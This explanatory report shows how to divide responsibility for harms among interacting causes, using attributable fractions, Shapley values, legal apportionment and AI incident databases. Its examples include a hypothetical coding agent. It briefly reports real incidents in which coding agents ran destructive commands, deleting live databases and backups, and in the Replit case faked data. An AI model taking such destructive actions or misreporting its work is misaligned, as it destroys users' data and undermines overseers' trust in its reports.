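From these risks alone, we can infer that between 67% and 79% of the cancers in men with both exposures required both. VanderWeele and Knol use the same data to show that an analyst can easily miss this. Smoking and asbestos together multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate effects (the ratio is 0.78), so someone testing for interaction on the multiplicative scale would conclude that each exposure weakens the other's effect.

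Luo and colleagues narrow the range to a single figure by using body weight as the second outcome. They attribute 71% of the cancers to smoking and asbestos together, 14% to smoking alone and 8% to asbestos alone. In another 4%, either exposure alone would have been enough, and about 3% would have happened anyway.

Luo and colleagues built the 71% into their data, though, so it is not a finding about lung cancer. They had no body weights for these men, so they generated them by computer from a mixture in which the type that needs both exposures had a share of 71.01%. The method then returned that share. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold exactly, but the evidence about smoking and asbestos still supports only a range from 67% to 79%. That range also rests on a forecast, because the cancers in the table are those expected over the following decade.

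Luo and colleagues also try the method on real data from 899 unemployed people in a trial of job-search training, with depressive symptoms as the second outcome. They drop the assumption that neither factor protects, so they have to estimate all 16 types. The results don't inspire much confidence, because the estimate for the largest type, 17.97%, lies outside its own 95% interval of 19.65% to 23.23%. A company with twelve relevant incidents a month would find it much harder to separate even five bell curves.

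### Playing a part without adding to the total

So far, this report has attributed an incident to a factor if the incident would not have happened without that factor. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, call the share of such cases the *excess fraction*. They distinguish it from the *etiologic fraction*, the share of cases in which the factor played a part, which can be much larger.

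In Greenland and Robins's example, 24 veterans exposed to radiation from a nuclear test develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. But it might have brought every case forward by five years. If six of the cases occurred in the last five years of the period, then without the radiation those six would have occurred after the period ended, and the other 18 would have occurred later within it. The radiation would then have played a part in all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction would be 100%. Both explanations fit the same counts, and even a larger study with a perfect comparison group couldn't show which is correct. They note that this matters under laws that compensate a victim only if the probability of causation exceeds 50%.

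*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains the gap with Rothman's model. A factor can be part of the sufficient cause that produced a person's disease even if another sufficient cause, without that factor, would have produced the disease later. If Jason Lemkin would have lost his data a week later anyway, the shared database was still a cause of the deletion, but it did not increase the number of users who had lost data by August.

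For the coding agent, 83% of incidents are attributable to broad permissions, so permissions therefore played a part in at least that share. The other two of the twelve incidents would have happened anyway, but broad permissions might still have contributed to them, so the true share could be as high as 100%. The company needs the 83% figure to predict how many incidents a repair will prevent.

Greenland and Robins identify a third quantity, which compares how fast cases occur. Suppose an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and deaths otherwise occur at a constant rate. The death rate doubles, so half of it is attributable to the exposure, although the exposure played a part in every death. The excess fraction depends on when the counting stops. It is 27% after the average survival time of unexposed people, and it approaches zero as follow-up continues, because everyone dies eventually.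 An AI company that counts users who have *ever* lost data has a milder form of this problem. If timing matters, it would do better to measure the delay, such as how much longer users go before their first loss when permissions are narrow.

### What confounding does to the results

All of these tests and ranges assume that the groups differ only in the two factors. Suppose that users who choose broad permissions and skip confirmation give the agent tasks that are three times as dangerous. On ordinary tasks, the true rates might be 1 with neither factor, 3 with broad permissions, 2 with no confirmation step and 4 with both, so the separate effects add up. On the dangerous tasks, the four rates would be 3, 9, 6 and 12.

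The company would observe 1, 3, 2 and 12, as in the example, and would conclude that at least eight of the twelve incidents needed both factors. The correct calculation for the dangerous tasks is 12 − 9 − 6 + 3 = 0, so between zero and three of the twelve incidents needed both. The share attributable to broad permissions would fall from 83% to 50%. Confounding can also hide real joint action, as it could if mostly experts switched off both safeguards and their skill prevented some incidents.

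A study of two factors has to deal with two sets of confounders, and VanderWeele and Knol warn that analysts often neglect this. In their example, a drug works better in people with a certain hair colour because hair colour is correlated with a gene that affects the response. A doctor could use hair colour to decide whom to treat, but dyeing someone's hair wouldn't make the drug work better.

Likewise, if the coding-agent company randomly assigned the confirmation step but let users choose their permissions, it would learn reliably which users benefit most from the step, but not whether narrowing their permissions would help, because broad permissions might only be a sign of dangerous tasks. To test whether the two factors act together, the company would have to assign both at random. This is easier with an AI agent than with smoking or asbestos because the company can do it in a test environment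 where nobody's files are at risk.

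## Can the causes be given shares that do add up?

The causes can be given shares that add up, but only with a rule for dividing the incidents that the separate shares count twice. For the coding agent, the separate counts of 14 and 11 incidents a month add up to 25, eight more than the joint count of 17. The rule has to subtract those eight from the count for permissions, from the count for the confirmation step, or split them between the two.

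### Removing the factors in order

One solution is to remove the factors one at a time and credit each with the further share of incidents that its removal prevents once the earlier factors are gone. This share is the factor's *sequential attributable fraction*. The statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced this approach in 1995 (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*).

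| Order of removal | Incidents credited to permissions | Incidents credited to the missing confirmation step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions first | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Confirmation step first | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Average of the two orders | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Every row adds up to 17, because each removal starts from where the previous one ended. But the shares depend heavily on the order. The missing confirmation step is assigned 11 incidents if the company fixes that first, and 3 if the company fixes permissions first.

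Real data can be just as sensitive. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, works through a French study that compared 200 people with oesophageal cancer and 775 without it. Drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day accounts for 70.9% of the cancers and smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day for 32.4%, while the joint fraction is 86.2%. If drinking goes first, smoking adds only 15.3%. If smoking goes first, drinking adds 53.8%. (These are raw figures, with no adjustment for confounding.)

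Sequential fractions are easy to interpret when the order is already settled. A health department that has cut heavy drinking and is now considering a campaign against smoking needs the 15.3% figure. Without such a plan, the order is debatable. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) reports that Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor that has the largest fraction by itself. In their example, smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%, which leaves 10.0% for dust. An employer with a dusty factory would favor that order, but the employees might prefer to start with dust.

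### Averaging over every order

Eide and Gefeller proposed giving each factor its *average attributable fraction*, the mean of its sequential fractions over all possible orders of removal. For the coding agent, this assigns 10 of the 27 incidents (37%) to permissions and 7 (26%) to the missing confirmation step. The other 10 would happen even after both repairs, so they are assigned to neither factor.

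With *K* factors there are *K*! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, give a formula that groups them:

average fraction of factor *k* = Σ [s! (K − s − 1)! / K!] × (joint fraction of *S* and *k* together − joint fraction of *S*)

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and *s* is the number of factors in *S*. With three factors, the weight is 1/3 for removing *k* first, 1/6 for removing it second, after one particular other factor, and 1/3 for removing it last.

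Ten factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but only 1,023 joint fractions need to be estimated, a number a computer can easily handle. Getting enough data is much harder. A company with 27 incidents a month can't measure separate rates for a thousand combinations of factors, so it would have to estimate most of them with a statistical model.

Game theorists already knew this average as the *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among people who contribute unequally. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which translate to incidents as follows:

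- The factors' shares add up to the joint total.
- Two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- A factor that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- A factor's share of two sets of incidents together is the sum of its shares of each set.

The case of two factors shows why these conditions allow only one division. The 17 preventable incidents are the sum of three parts: 14 for removing broad permissions, 11 for adding the confirmation step, and a correction of −8 that applies only when the company does both. The fourth condition lets us divide each part separately. The confirmation step makes no difference to the 14, so permissions get all of it, and the confirmation step gets all of the 11 for the same reason. The correction affects both factors alike, so each gets −4. Permissions therefore get 14 − 4 = 10, and the confirmation step gets 11 − 4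 = 7.

Ferguson and O'Connell consider average fractions the most convincing of the proposals for shares that add up. The first three conditions are hard to object to. Several other rules also satisfy them, though, so the case for average fractions depends heavily on the fourth, which is more a requirement of good bookkeeping than of fairness.

### Dividing responsibility for a single case

Average fractions divide a month's incidents, but a court or an insurer usually has one case to deal with. Shanshan Luo, who led the attempt to separate response types using body weight, took up that problem in a second paper in June 2026. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. They first decide how to divide responsibility for each response type:

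| Response type | Smoking | Asbestos | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Either suffices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only smoking matters | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only asbestos matters | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Happens anyway | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody knows which type this worker is, so they average the rows, weighting each by the probability of that type among people with both exposures and the disease. Besides the division in the table, they assume that there is no confounding, that neither exposure ever protects anyone, and that neither exposure causes the other. The result is

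share of the first factor = (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁

with the same four rates as before. The second factor's share has r₁₀ and r₀₁ the other way round, and r₀₀/r₁₁ is left for neither. With the risks from the Norwegian screening data, smoking gets 51.77%, asbestos gets 45.57%, and 2.66% goes to neither.

The precision is surprising, since the same risks could only narrow the share of cancers that needed both exposures to between 67% and 79%. The coding agent shows how this is possible. Of the 12 incidents in sessions with both factors, 8 + *e* needed both, 2 − *e* depended only on permissions, and either factor would have sufficed for the unknown number *e*. Permissions therefore get

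½(8 + *e*) + ½*e* + (2 − *e*) = 6

and *e* cancels. It also cancels for the missing step, which gets 5. The shares are 50% for permissions, 42% for the missing step and 8% for neither.

With two factors, this rule is the Shapley value. In sessions with both, removing the first factor first lowers the rate from r₁₁ to r₀₁. Removing it second lowers the rate from r₁₀ to r₀₀. The average of the two reductions, as a share of r₁₁, is

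½[(r₁₁ − r₀₁) + (r₁₀ − r₀₀)] / r₁₁ = (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁

which is exactly the formula of Luo and colleagues. The monthly totals agree too. Permissions get 6 incidents from the sessions with both factors and 4 of the 6 in sessions with broad permissions alone, which makes 10. The missing step gets 5 and 2, which makes 7.

The June paper interprets a 50% share for broad permissions as their average responsibility over everything that might have happened in such a session, if we choose to split responsibility equally whenever both factors matter.

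### The equal split is a convention

That decision doesn't come from the data. The rule would attribute yellow shanks, the trait of fowl that requires both certain genes and yellow corn, 50% to genes and 50% to diet. No experiment on fowl could change this split, because the rule gives 50% to each of any two jointly needed causes. Rothman and Greenland conclude from the same example that there is "no reasonable way to allocate" part of the causation to either. *Shapley values an introductory example*, which recommends the Shapley value for its common-sense properties, also concedes that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct.

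The equal split also hides a difference that matters for repairs. With the two redundant software faults, the corruption rate is 10 when either or both are present, so the formula gives each fault (10 + 10 − 10 − 0)/20, or 50%. If the faults cause corruption only together, the rate is 10 when both are present and zero otherwise, so the formula gives each (10 + 0 − 0 − 0)/20, also 50%. Yet repairing one fault prevents none of the corruption in the first system and all of it in the second. This is also why *e* cancels. The rule treats incidents that needed both factors exactly like those where either was enough, so the shares can be calculated without knowing how many needed both.

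The average handles redundant faults better than the ordinary attributable fraction, which is 0% for each of them. An engineer who saw 50% and 50% would at least know that the faults mattered.

There are other ways to divide the overlap. *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors* (Price and MacNicoll, 2015) shows that for relative and attributable risks, the game-theory solution is the same as splitting interactions with equal weights, so the real problem is choosing the weights. It also discusses weights proportional to each factor's separate risk. In the coding-agent sessions with both factors, broad permissions alone add 2 incidents to the baseline of 1, the missing step alone adds 1, and the combination adds another 8. Dividing the 8 in the ratio 2:1 gives permissions 61% and the missing step 31%, compared with 50% and 42% under the equal split.

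Proportional weights meet Shapley's first three conditions but not the fourth. Awkwardly, they give no share to a factor that causes no incidents by itself, even if none of the joint incidents would have happened without it. With three factors, the choice between equal and proportional weights can also change the ranking. Suppose the factors separately add 3, 1 and 5 incidents, and the second and third together add another 6. Equal weights give the factors 3, 4 and 8 incidents, while proportional weights give them 3, 2 and 10, which moves the second factor from above the first to below it.

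Luo and colleagues test four sets of rules on the Norwegian data:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between the factors that matter | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Large share for background causes | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Harsher on smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Harsher on the workplace | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The last two rules give ranges because *e* no longer cancels. For *e* to cancel, a factor's shares in the "needs both" and "either suffices" rows must have the same total as its shares in the two rows where only one exposure matters. Under the rule that is harsher on the workplace, smoking's shares total 70% in the first pair of rows and 80% in the second.

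Still, the ranges are only about one percentage point wide, while smoking's share changes by almost thirty points from one rule to another. Luo and colleagues note that under the third rule, investigators can conclude that smoking bears primary responsibility without knowing its exact share. Under the fourth rule, the same reasoning applied to the same four risks makes asbestos the primary contributor. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of rule, which Luo and colleagues leave to experts in law or epidemiology.

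The data do matter when one cause is dominant. In a hypothetical variant, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone to 4%, close to the 4.51% for both exposures. Asbestos then gets a larger share than smoking under all four rules. Its share ranges from 45% under the rule that favours background causes to about 87% under the rule that attributes more to the workplace.

### Changing the list of factors

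Shapley's conditions apply to a list of factors that someone has to write. Suppose an incident needed both broad permissions and a missing confirmation step, so each gets a half. If an investigator instead lists the permissions as two factors, the right to delete files and access to the whole account, both of which the incident needed, then each of the three factors gets a third. The missing step's share falls from a half to a third, although the incident is the same and a confirmation step would still have prevented it.

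In the Replit deletion, the shared database, the unenforceable freeze and the agent's commands would get a third each if all three were necessary. Counting the empty queries as well would reduce each share to a quarter. An AI developer could reduce the model's share by listing every configuration error separately, and a customer could increase it by listing several of the model's mistakes separately.

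Leaving a cause off the list can also change the shares substantially. The coding-agent calculation omits the agent's own decision to delete something it shouldn't. If none of the incidents would have happened without such a decision, it belongs on the list as much as the permissions do. When it is included, the shares in sessions with both other factors become 43% for the agent's decision, 31% for permissions and 26% for the missing step. The 8% for neither factor disappears, because those incidents also needed the decision.

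Ordinary attributable fractions don't have this problem. Narrowing permissions prevents ten of the twelve incidents however anyone describes the other causes.

A partial remedy is to agree on broad groups first, such as the model, its configuration and the user, and to divide responsibility between the groups before dividing it within them. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value from game theory, does this. Splitting permissions into two factors would then not change the model's share. But people still have to choose the groups, and a company with one group for configuration and another for "user error" will get different shares from a company that combines them.

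### When one factor causes another

Averaging treats every order as equally good. Mason and Tu object that the order isn't arbitrary if one factor causes another. Smoking in pregnancy raises the chance of low birth weight, which in turn raises the chance of intellectual disability. They argue that smoking should come first, because the harm it causes through low birth weight should be attributed to smoking, and that low birth weight should get only what remains.

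Suppose that in the coding agent's 10,000 sessions with both factors, the confirmation step was missing *because* the user had granted broad permissions, perhaps through a single setting for "full autonomy". Narrowing the permissions would then also restore the step, and the rate in those sessions would fall from 12 to 1 instead of 2. Narrowing the permissions first would therefore prevent 15 incidents a month instead of 14, leaving only 2 for the confirmation step to prevent. If the confirmation step were restored first, it would still prevent 11, and narrowing the permissions would then prevent 6.

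Mason and Tu's causal order assigns 15 incidents to permissions and 2 to the missing confirmation step. Averaging over both orders assigns them 10.5 and 6.5. The causal order is better for tracing harm back to its origin, but a manager could badly misread the 2 as the number of incidents that adding the step would prevent. Adding it without changing permissions would still prevent 11. Where to place the origin is also partly a choice, since something led users to grant broad permissions.

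Mason and Tu also handle interactions differently, giving them a separate entry instead of dividing them among the causes. In one of their invented examples, the separate fractions for two unrelated risk factors add up to 33.33% of 42 cases and the joint fraction is 52.38%, so the remaining 19.05%, or eight cases, goes to the interaction. For the original coding-agent example, ignoring the slight association between the factors, the entries would be 52% for permissions, 41% for the missing step and −30% for the interaction, which add up to the joint 63%. A negative share is hard to explain to a finance department, but it shows that the repairs overlap.

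They also criticise Eide and Gefeller for assuming that factors don't interact. This criticism seems wrong, because the sequential fractions for the coding agent are correct even though its two factors interact strongly. The fractions include the interaction in the factors' own shares and don't show it separately.

Ferguson and colleagues keep the averaging but account for the causal links between factors. They point out that removing an earlier factor prevents some cases directly and also changes how common the later factors are. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and fits a statistical model to each variable given its direct causes. To remove a factor, they set it to its reference level for everybody, then simulate the variables it affects, the variables those affect, and so on up to the disease. Repeating this for many random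 orders of removal gives the average fractions.

They applied it to ten risk factors for stroke, using patients and controls from 32 countries. Physical inactivity had an average fraction of 16.5% when the graph left out its effects on later factors such as blood pressure, and 19.5% when it included them. Including those effects slightly lowered the average fraction for high blood pressure, from 23.8% to 23.0%. The total for all ten factors was 88.6% in both versions.

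The changes are modest because each share is an average over different orders of removal, and inactivity gets credit for its effect on blood pressure only in the orders that remove inactivity before blood pressure. The figure for removing inactivity first changed considerably more. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the results depend on the graph being right, and that some arrows might point the wrong way, for instance if people drink less after a diagnosis of heart trouble.

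An AI company has an advantage here because it can often inspect its own software to see how the factors are linked, for example by checking whether one setting switches off another. If it does, Luo and colleagues' formula doesn't apply, since it assumes that neither factor causes the other.

### Why anyone needs a total of 100%

Defenders of shares that add up reply, on practical grounds, that some decisions require a total. Price and MacNicoll list public health management, government compensation programmes and litigation. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, also lists apportioning responsibility in liability law as a use of attributable fractions.

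Suppose the maker of the coding agent and the host of the users' files have agreed to compensate users. The host is responsible for the broad permissions, and the maker for the missing confirmation step. If each paid its attributable fraction of the losses in sessions with both factors, together they would pay $158 for every $100 lost. Under the equal split, the host pays $50 and the maker pays $42, which leaves $8 for the losses that would have happened without either factor.

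The equal split is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Anyone can calculate it from four rates, it doesn't depend on the unknown *e*, and the two companies can agree on the list of factors before they know who will gain from it. But the need for a total justifies having some rule, not this one in particular. The companies could just as well agree on proportional weights or a flat half each.

The agreed shares are not measurements. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, object that average attributable fractions do not represent the proportion of cases an exposure caused. The shares also don't predict the effect of a repair. The average share for permissions is ten incidents a month, but narrowing them prevents 14 if the company does it first and 6 if it does it second, so a budget based on ten will be wrong either way.

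### Shares of fault in court

The most familiar shares that add up to 100% come from courts, but these mostly divide legal responsibility rather than causal contribution. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek.

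If an attentive driver would have braked in time, and a better system would have stopped the car or refused to operate on that road, the crash required both failures. Each failure then has an attributable fraction of 100%, and an equal split would give each 50%. The jury's 33% doesn't contradict either figure, because jurors who divide fault also weigh what each party owed to other people and how badly it behaved. Crash rates can't show how a distracted driver compares with a manufacturer on those points. The punitive damages are even further from a causal share, because they punish conduct and were imposed only on Tesla.

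The verdict may not stand. In February 2026 the judge refused to set it aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), another Chinese report. But in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Their main arguments concern the size of the punitive award, not the 33%.

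Some courts don't divide responsibility at all. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about someone who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure both at work and through the general environment. Exposure at work had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, an attributable fraction of 15%. A common legal test requires the exposure to have at least doubled the risk, so that it is more likely than not to have caused the disease. The court still held the employer fully liable, because it had "materially increased the risk".

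British law had tried proportional shares for this disease a few years earlier. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords ruled that each negligent employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Victims whose other employers had gone out of business would have lost part of their compensation, and within months Parliament passed a law making each employer liable for the whole amount.

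## What can AI incident databases say about causes?

Every share calculated so far used incident rates from sessions with and without each factor. People outside the company that runs an AI system rarely have these rates, but they do have public databases, which editors or language models compile mostly from news stories. Counting how often each cause appears in these databases helps show how incidents happen, but the counts aren't attributable fractions, and the databases lack the information needed to convert them.

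### How the databases record causes

The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database held about 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Contributors submit reports, and editors make a causal judgment when deciding which ones describe an incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system.

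The AI system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. But nearly every incident in the database is attributable to AI because the rule requires it, so nobody can use the database to find out what share of harm AI causes. The rule can also exclude incidents with redundant causes. If an AI system and a careless employee would each have produced the same harm, the harm would have happened without the AI, and a strict editor would leave the incident out.

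Editors then fill in four core fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. None of these fields is for causes. Other people add causes by applying separate classification schemes to the records.

One of these schemes is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it to record technical causes, such as biased training data. Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they only think it likely. In a pilot with 41 incidents, annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. About half of all their labels, including those for goals and methods, were only "potential".

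News stories seldom explain how a system failed, so annotators have to infer much of the explanation. They look up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal, such as translation, and use the causes recorded there as a guide. This is a sensible way to guess the cause of one incident, but it makes the totals for each cause partly self-reinforcing, because a cause that annotators recorded for several early translation failures becomes the natural guess for the next one.

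GMF also covers only technical causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that this fits badly with incidents in which nothing technical failed, such as a deepfake that did what its maker wanted. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) links the technical emphasis to aviation safety, which inspired the database. By 2024, annotators had applied GMF to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The survey *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) says that no classification scheme yet covers the whole database.

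MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, developed it to organise 1,725 risks that other researchers had described, and MIT's incident tracker now uses a language model to apply it to the AI Incident Database. It has three fields:

- The entity responsible is AI, a human or "other".
- The intent is intentional, unintentional or "other".
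- The timing is before deployment, after deployment or "other".

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that about half of the incidents are labeled "intentional" and only 2% are labeled "pre-deployment". The "pre-deployment" label describes when an incident happened, not when its causes arose, so we can't conclude from the 2% figure that little goes wrong before an AI system is released. A flaw in a model's training may first contribute to harm months later, after release, and that incident would be correctly labeled "post-deployment".

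The largest collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Language models select both from the news. The OECD has also published a common form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) cut 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whoever fills in the form says whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can add categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error.

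The distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor is close to the legal question of proximate cause. Rothman's model has no such distinction, because every component of a sufficient cause is equally necessary. A company that learned its agent was only a contributing factor would be wrong to infer that a better agent would have made less difference. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that governments may need additional guidelines if they want information about causes.

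The Agent Incident Registry, which dates from September 2026, has the most detailed fields. Kumar and colleagues record how independently the agent was acting, what triggered the event, which safeguards the sources mention, and whether the agent acted by itself or a person acted on its output.

### One label or several

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes an incident that is easy to label in more than one way. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to another server using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool for setting up and removing servers, and deleted the live system and its backups. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards".

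Suppose that is right and that both were necessary. If a field allows only one value, as MIT's "entity" does, a coder could defend "AI", because the agent ran the commands, or "human", because Grigorev relied on it too much. Either choice leaves the other cause out of the totals. This has already happened with the Replit deletion. The automatic classifier chose "AI" as the entity and filed the AI Incident Database's record under "lack of capability or robustness". Both labels are reasonable, but counting them would not show that a separate database would have prevented the deletion.

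A field that accepts several values records both causes but creates a different problem. A hundred incidents like Grigorev's would produce 100 labels for overreliance and 100 for insufficient safeguards. A pie chart of the 200 labels would give each cause 50%, although removing either one would have prevented all 100 incidents.

The Agent Incident Registry allows several risk codes per record and marks one as primary. Kumar and colleagues took the codes from a list of ten security risks for agents from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. They made 964 code assignments across 451 records, an average of 2.14 each. Counting only the primary codes leaves out 513 of those assignments, while counting all of them as percentages of records gives a total of 214%. Kumar and colleagues avoid both problems by using the codes to find records rather than to rank risks.

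Labels also vary with the person or program that writes them. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes what the agent did and mentions safeguards only as a concern that the incident raised. The monitor's summaries list missing safeguards as a cause for only one of the two deletions, although the two were much alike.

Incident databases would be better if they recorded each factor separately as present, absent or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be made mutually exclusive and still cover everything. This is the wrong goal for single causes, because real incidents have several, but combinations of causes are mutually exclusive. Every session in the coding-agent example has only broad permissions, only a missing confirmation step, both or neither, and those four groups were enough to calculate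 everything else.

Even a good set of fields would probably miss redundant causes. *AUDITA* (2026) sorts public accident data by causal pattern, including accidents in which machines started unexpectedly during maintenance. Whenever an accident in the data involved several failures, all of them were needed to cause it, so none was redundant. Redundancy may be rare, or investigators may not have looked for a second cause.

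### Why label counts are not attributable fractions

In the coding-agent example, 18 of the 27 monthly incidents happened in sessions with broad permissions. A database with perfect labels would therefore show broad permissions in 67% of incidents. Narrowing the permissions would prevent only 14 of the 27, or 52%, because the other four would have happened anyway. The two figures are connected:

attributable fraction in the population = share of incidents with the factor × attributable fraction among the exposed

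For broad permissions, this is 18/27 × 14/18 = 14/27. A database can provide at most the first fraction. The second depends on what would have happened with narrow permissions, which no list of incidents contains.

The label count does provide a ceiling, since narrowing permissions can't prevent incidents in sessions where they were already narrow. If the labels are complete and the incidents are typical, a factor that appears in 5% of incidents can't account for more than 5% of them. This is quite useful for ruling out causes that get more attention than they deserve. For common factors the ceiling is nearly worthless, as the first row of this table illustrates:

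| Factor | Share of sessions | Share of incidents | Share of incidents attributable to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark colour scheme | 90% | about 90% | 0% |
| Broad permissions | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| No confirmation step | 30% | 59% | 41% |

If 90% of sessions use a harmless dark colour scheme, about 90% of incidents will involve it too, and a ranking by label count will list it as the leading cause. Comparison with the first column shows that the colour scheme is no more common among incidents than among sessions in general, while broad permissions are more than twice as common among incidents.

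A popular AI model can look dangerous just because it is widely used. If 90% of coding agents ran on one model, it would appear in about 90% of their incidents even if it were no worse than its competitors. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's high incident count may simply reflect how many products it has.

If annotators labelled a factor only when it made a difference, the label count would give the attributable fraction, but they may not have the information to do this. They would need to label broad permissions in 14 incidents instead of 18, and the log may contain nothing to distinguish those 14 from the other four. Paeth and colleagues concede that it can be impossible to know what would have happened without the AI system. Even the developer may have incomplete logs, or none.

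### Which incidents get into a database

All this assumes that the database contains every incident, or at least a fair sample. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that developers have little incentive to share what they find. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions for an incident to appear in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to somebody who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Sudden and dramatic harms to English-speaking victims are the most likely to meet these conditions. The AI Incident Database usually leaves out near misses that a built-in safeguard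 stopped.

Missing incidents distort the share of incidents attributed to a factor when that factor affects the chance of publicity. If a database captured one in ten incidents of every kind, the label shares would be the same on average as if it had captured them all. But broad permissions surely affect publicity, since an agent with access to a whole account can delete more. Suppose 18 of 27 incidents involve broad permissions, and journalists cover half of those and one in nine of the others. They would write about nine incidents with broad permissions and one without. Broad permissions would then appear in 90% of the published incidents instead of 67%, even if every incident were labelled correctly.

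The usual analyses don't correct for this. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes a word cloud of failure causes, in which bias, inaccuracy, prediction errors and adversarial attacks stand out. It also warns that the data can't give the probability of an incident, because some incidents go unreported and nobody knows how many systems are in use. For the same reasons, the size of a word in the cloud doesn't measure the importance of that cause.

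### Autonomy and harm in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is a good test of how far careful labelling can go. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of these (38%). Many of the others describe attacks that researchers showed would work, or weaknesses they reported to the vendor before anyone exploited them.

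Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share with real harm rises steeply with the agent's autonomy. The counts in the paper's appendix also show why:

| How the agent worked | Records | With real harm | From real-world events | Real harm among real-world events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Needed approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
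| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

Here, "real-world events" means attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The remaining records are researchers' demonstrations and weaknesses reported to vendors, which almost never involve harm.

The percentages with real harm can't be treated as rates, because they closely follow the column next to them. Most of the records about assistants come from researchers looking for weaknesses, while most of those about fully autonomous agents come from things going wrong. If the percentages were rates, the 8% for agents that needed approval and the 54% for fully autonomous ones would suggest that (54 − 8)/54, or 85%, of the harm from fully autonomous agents was attributable to the lack of approval.

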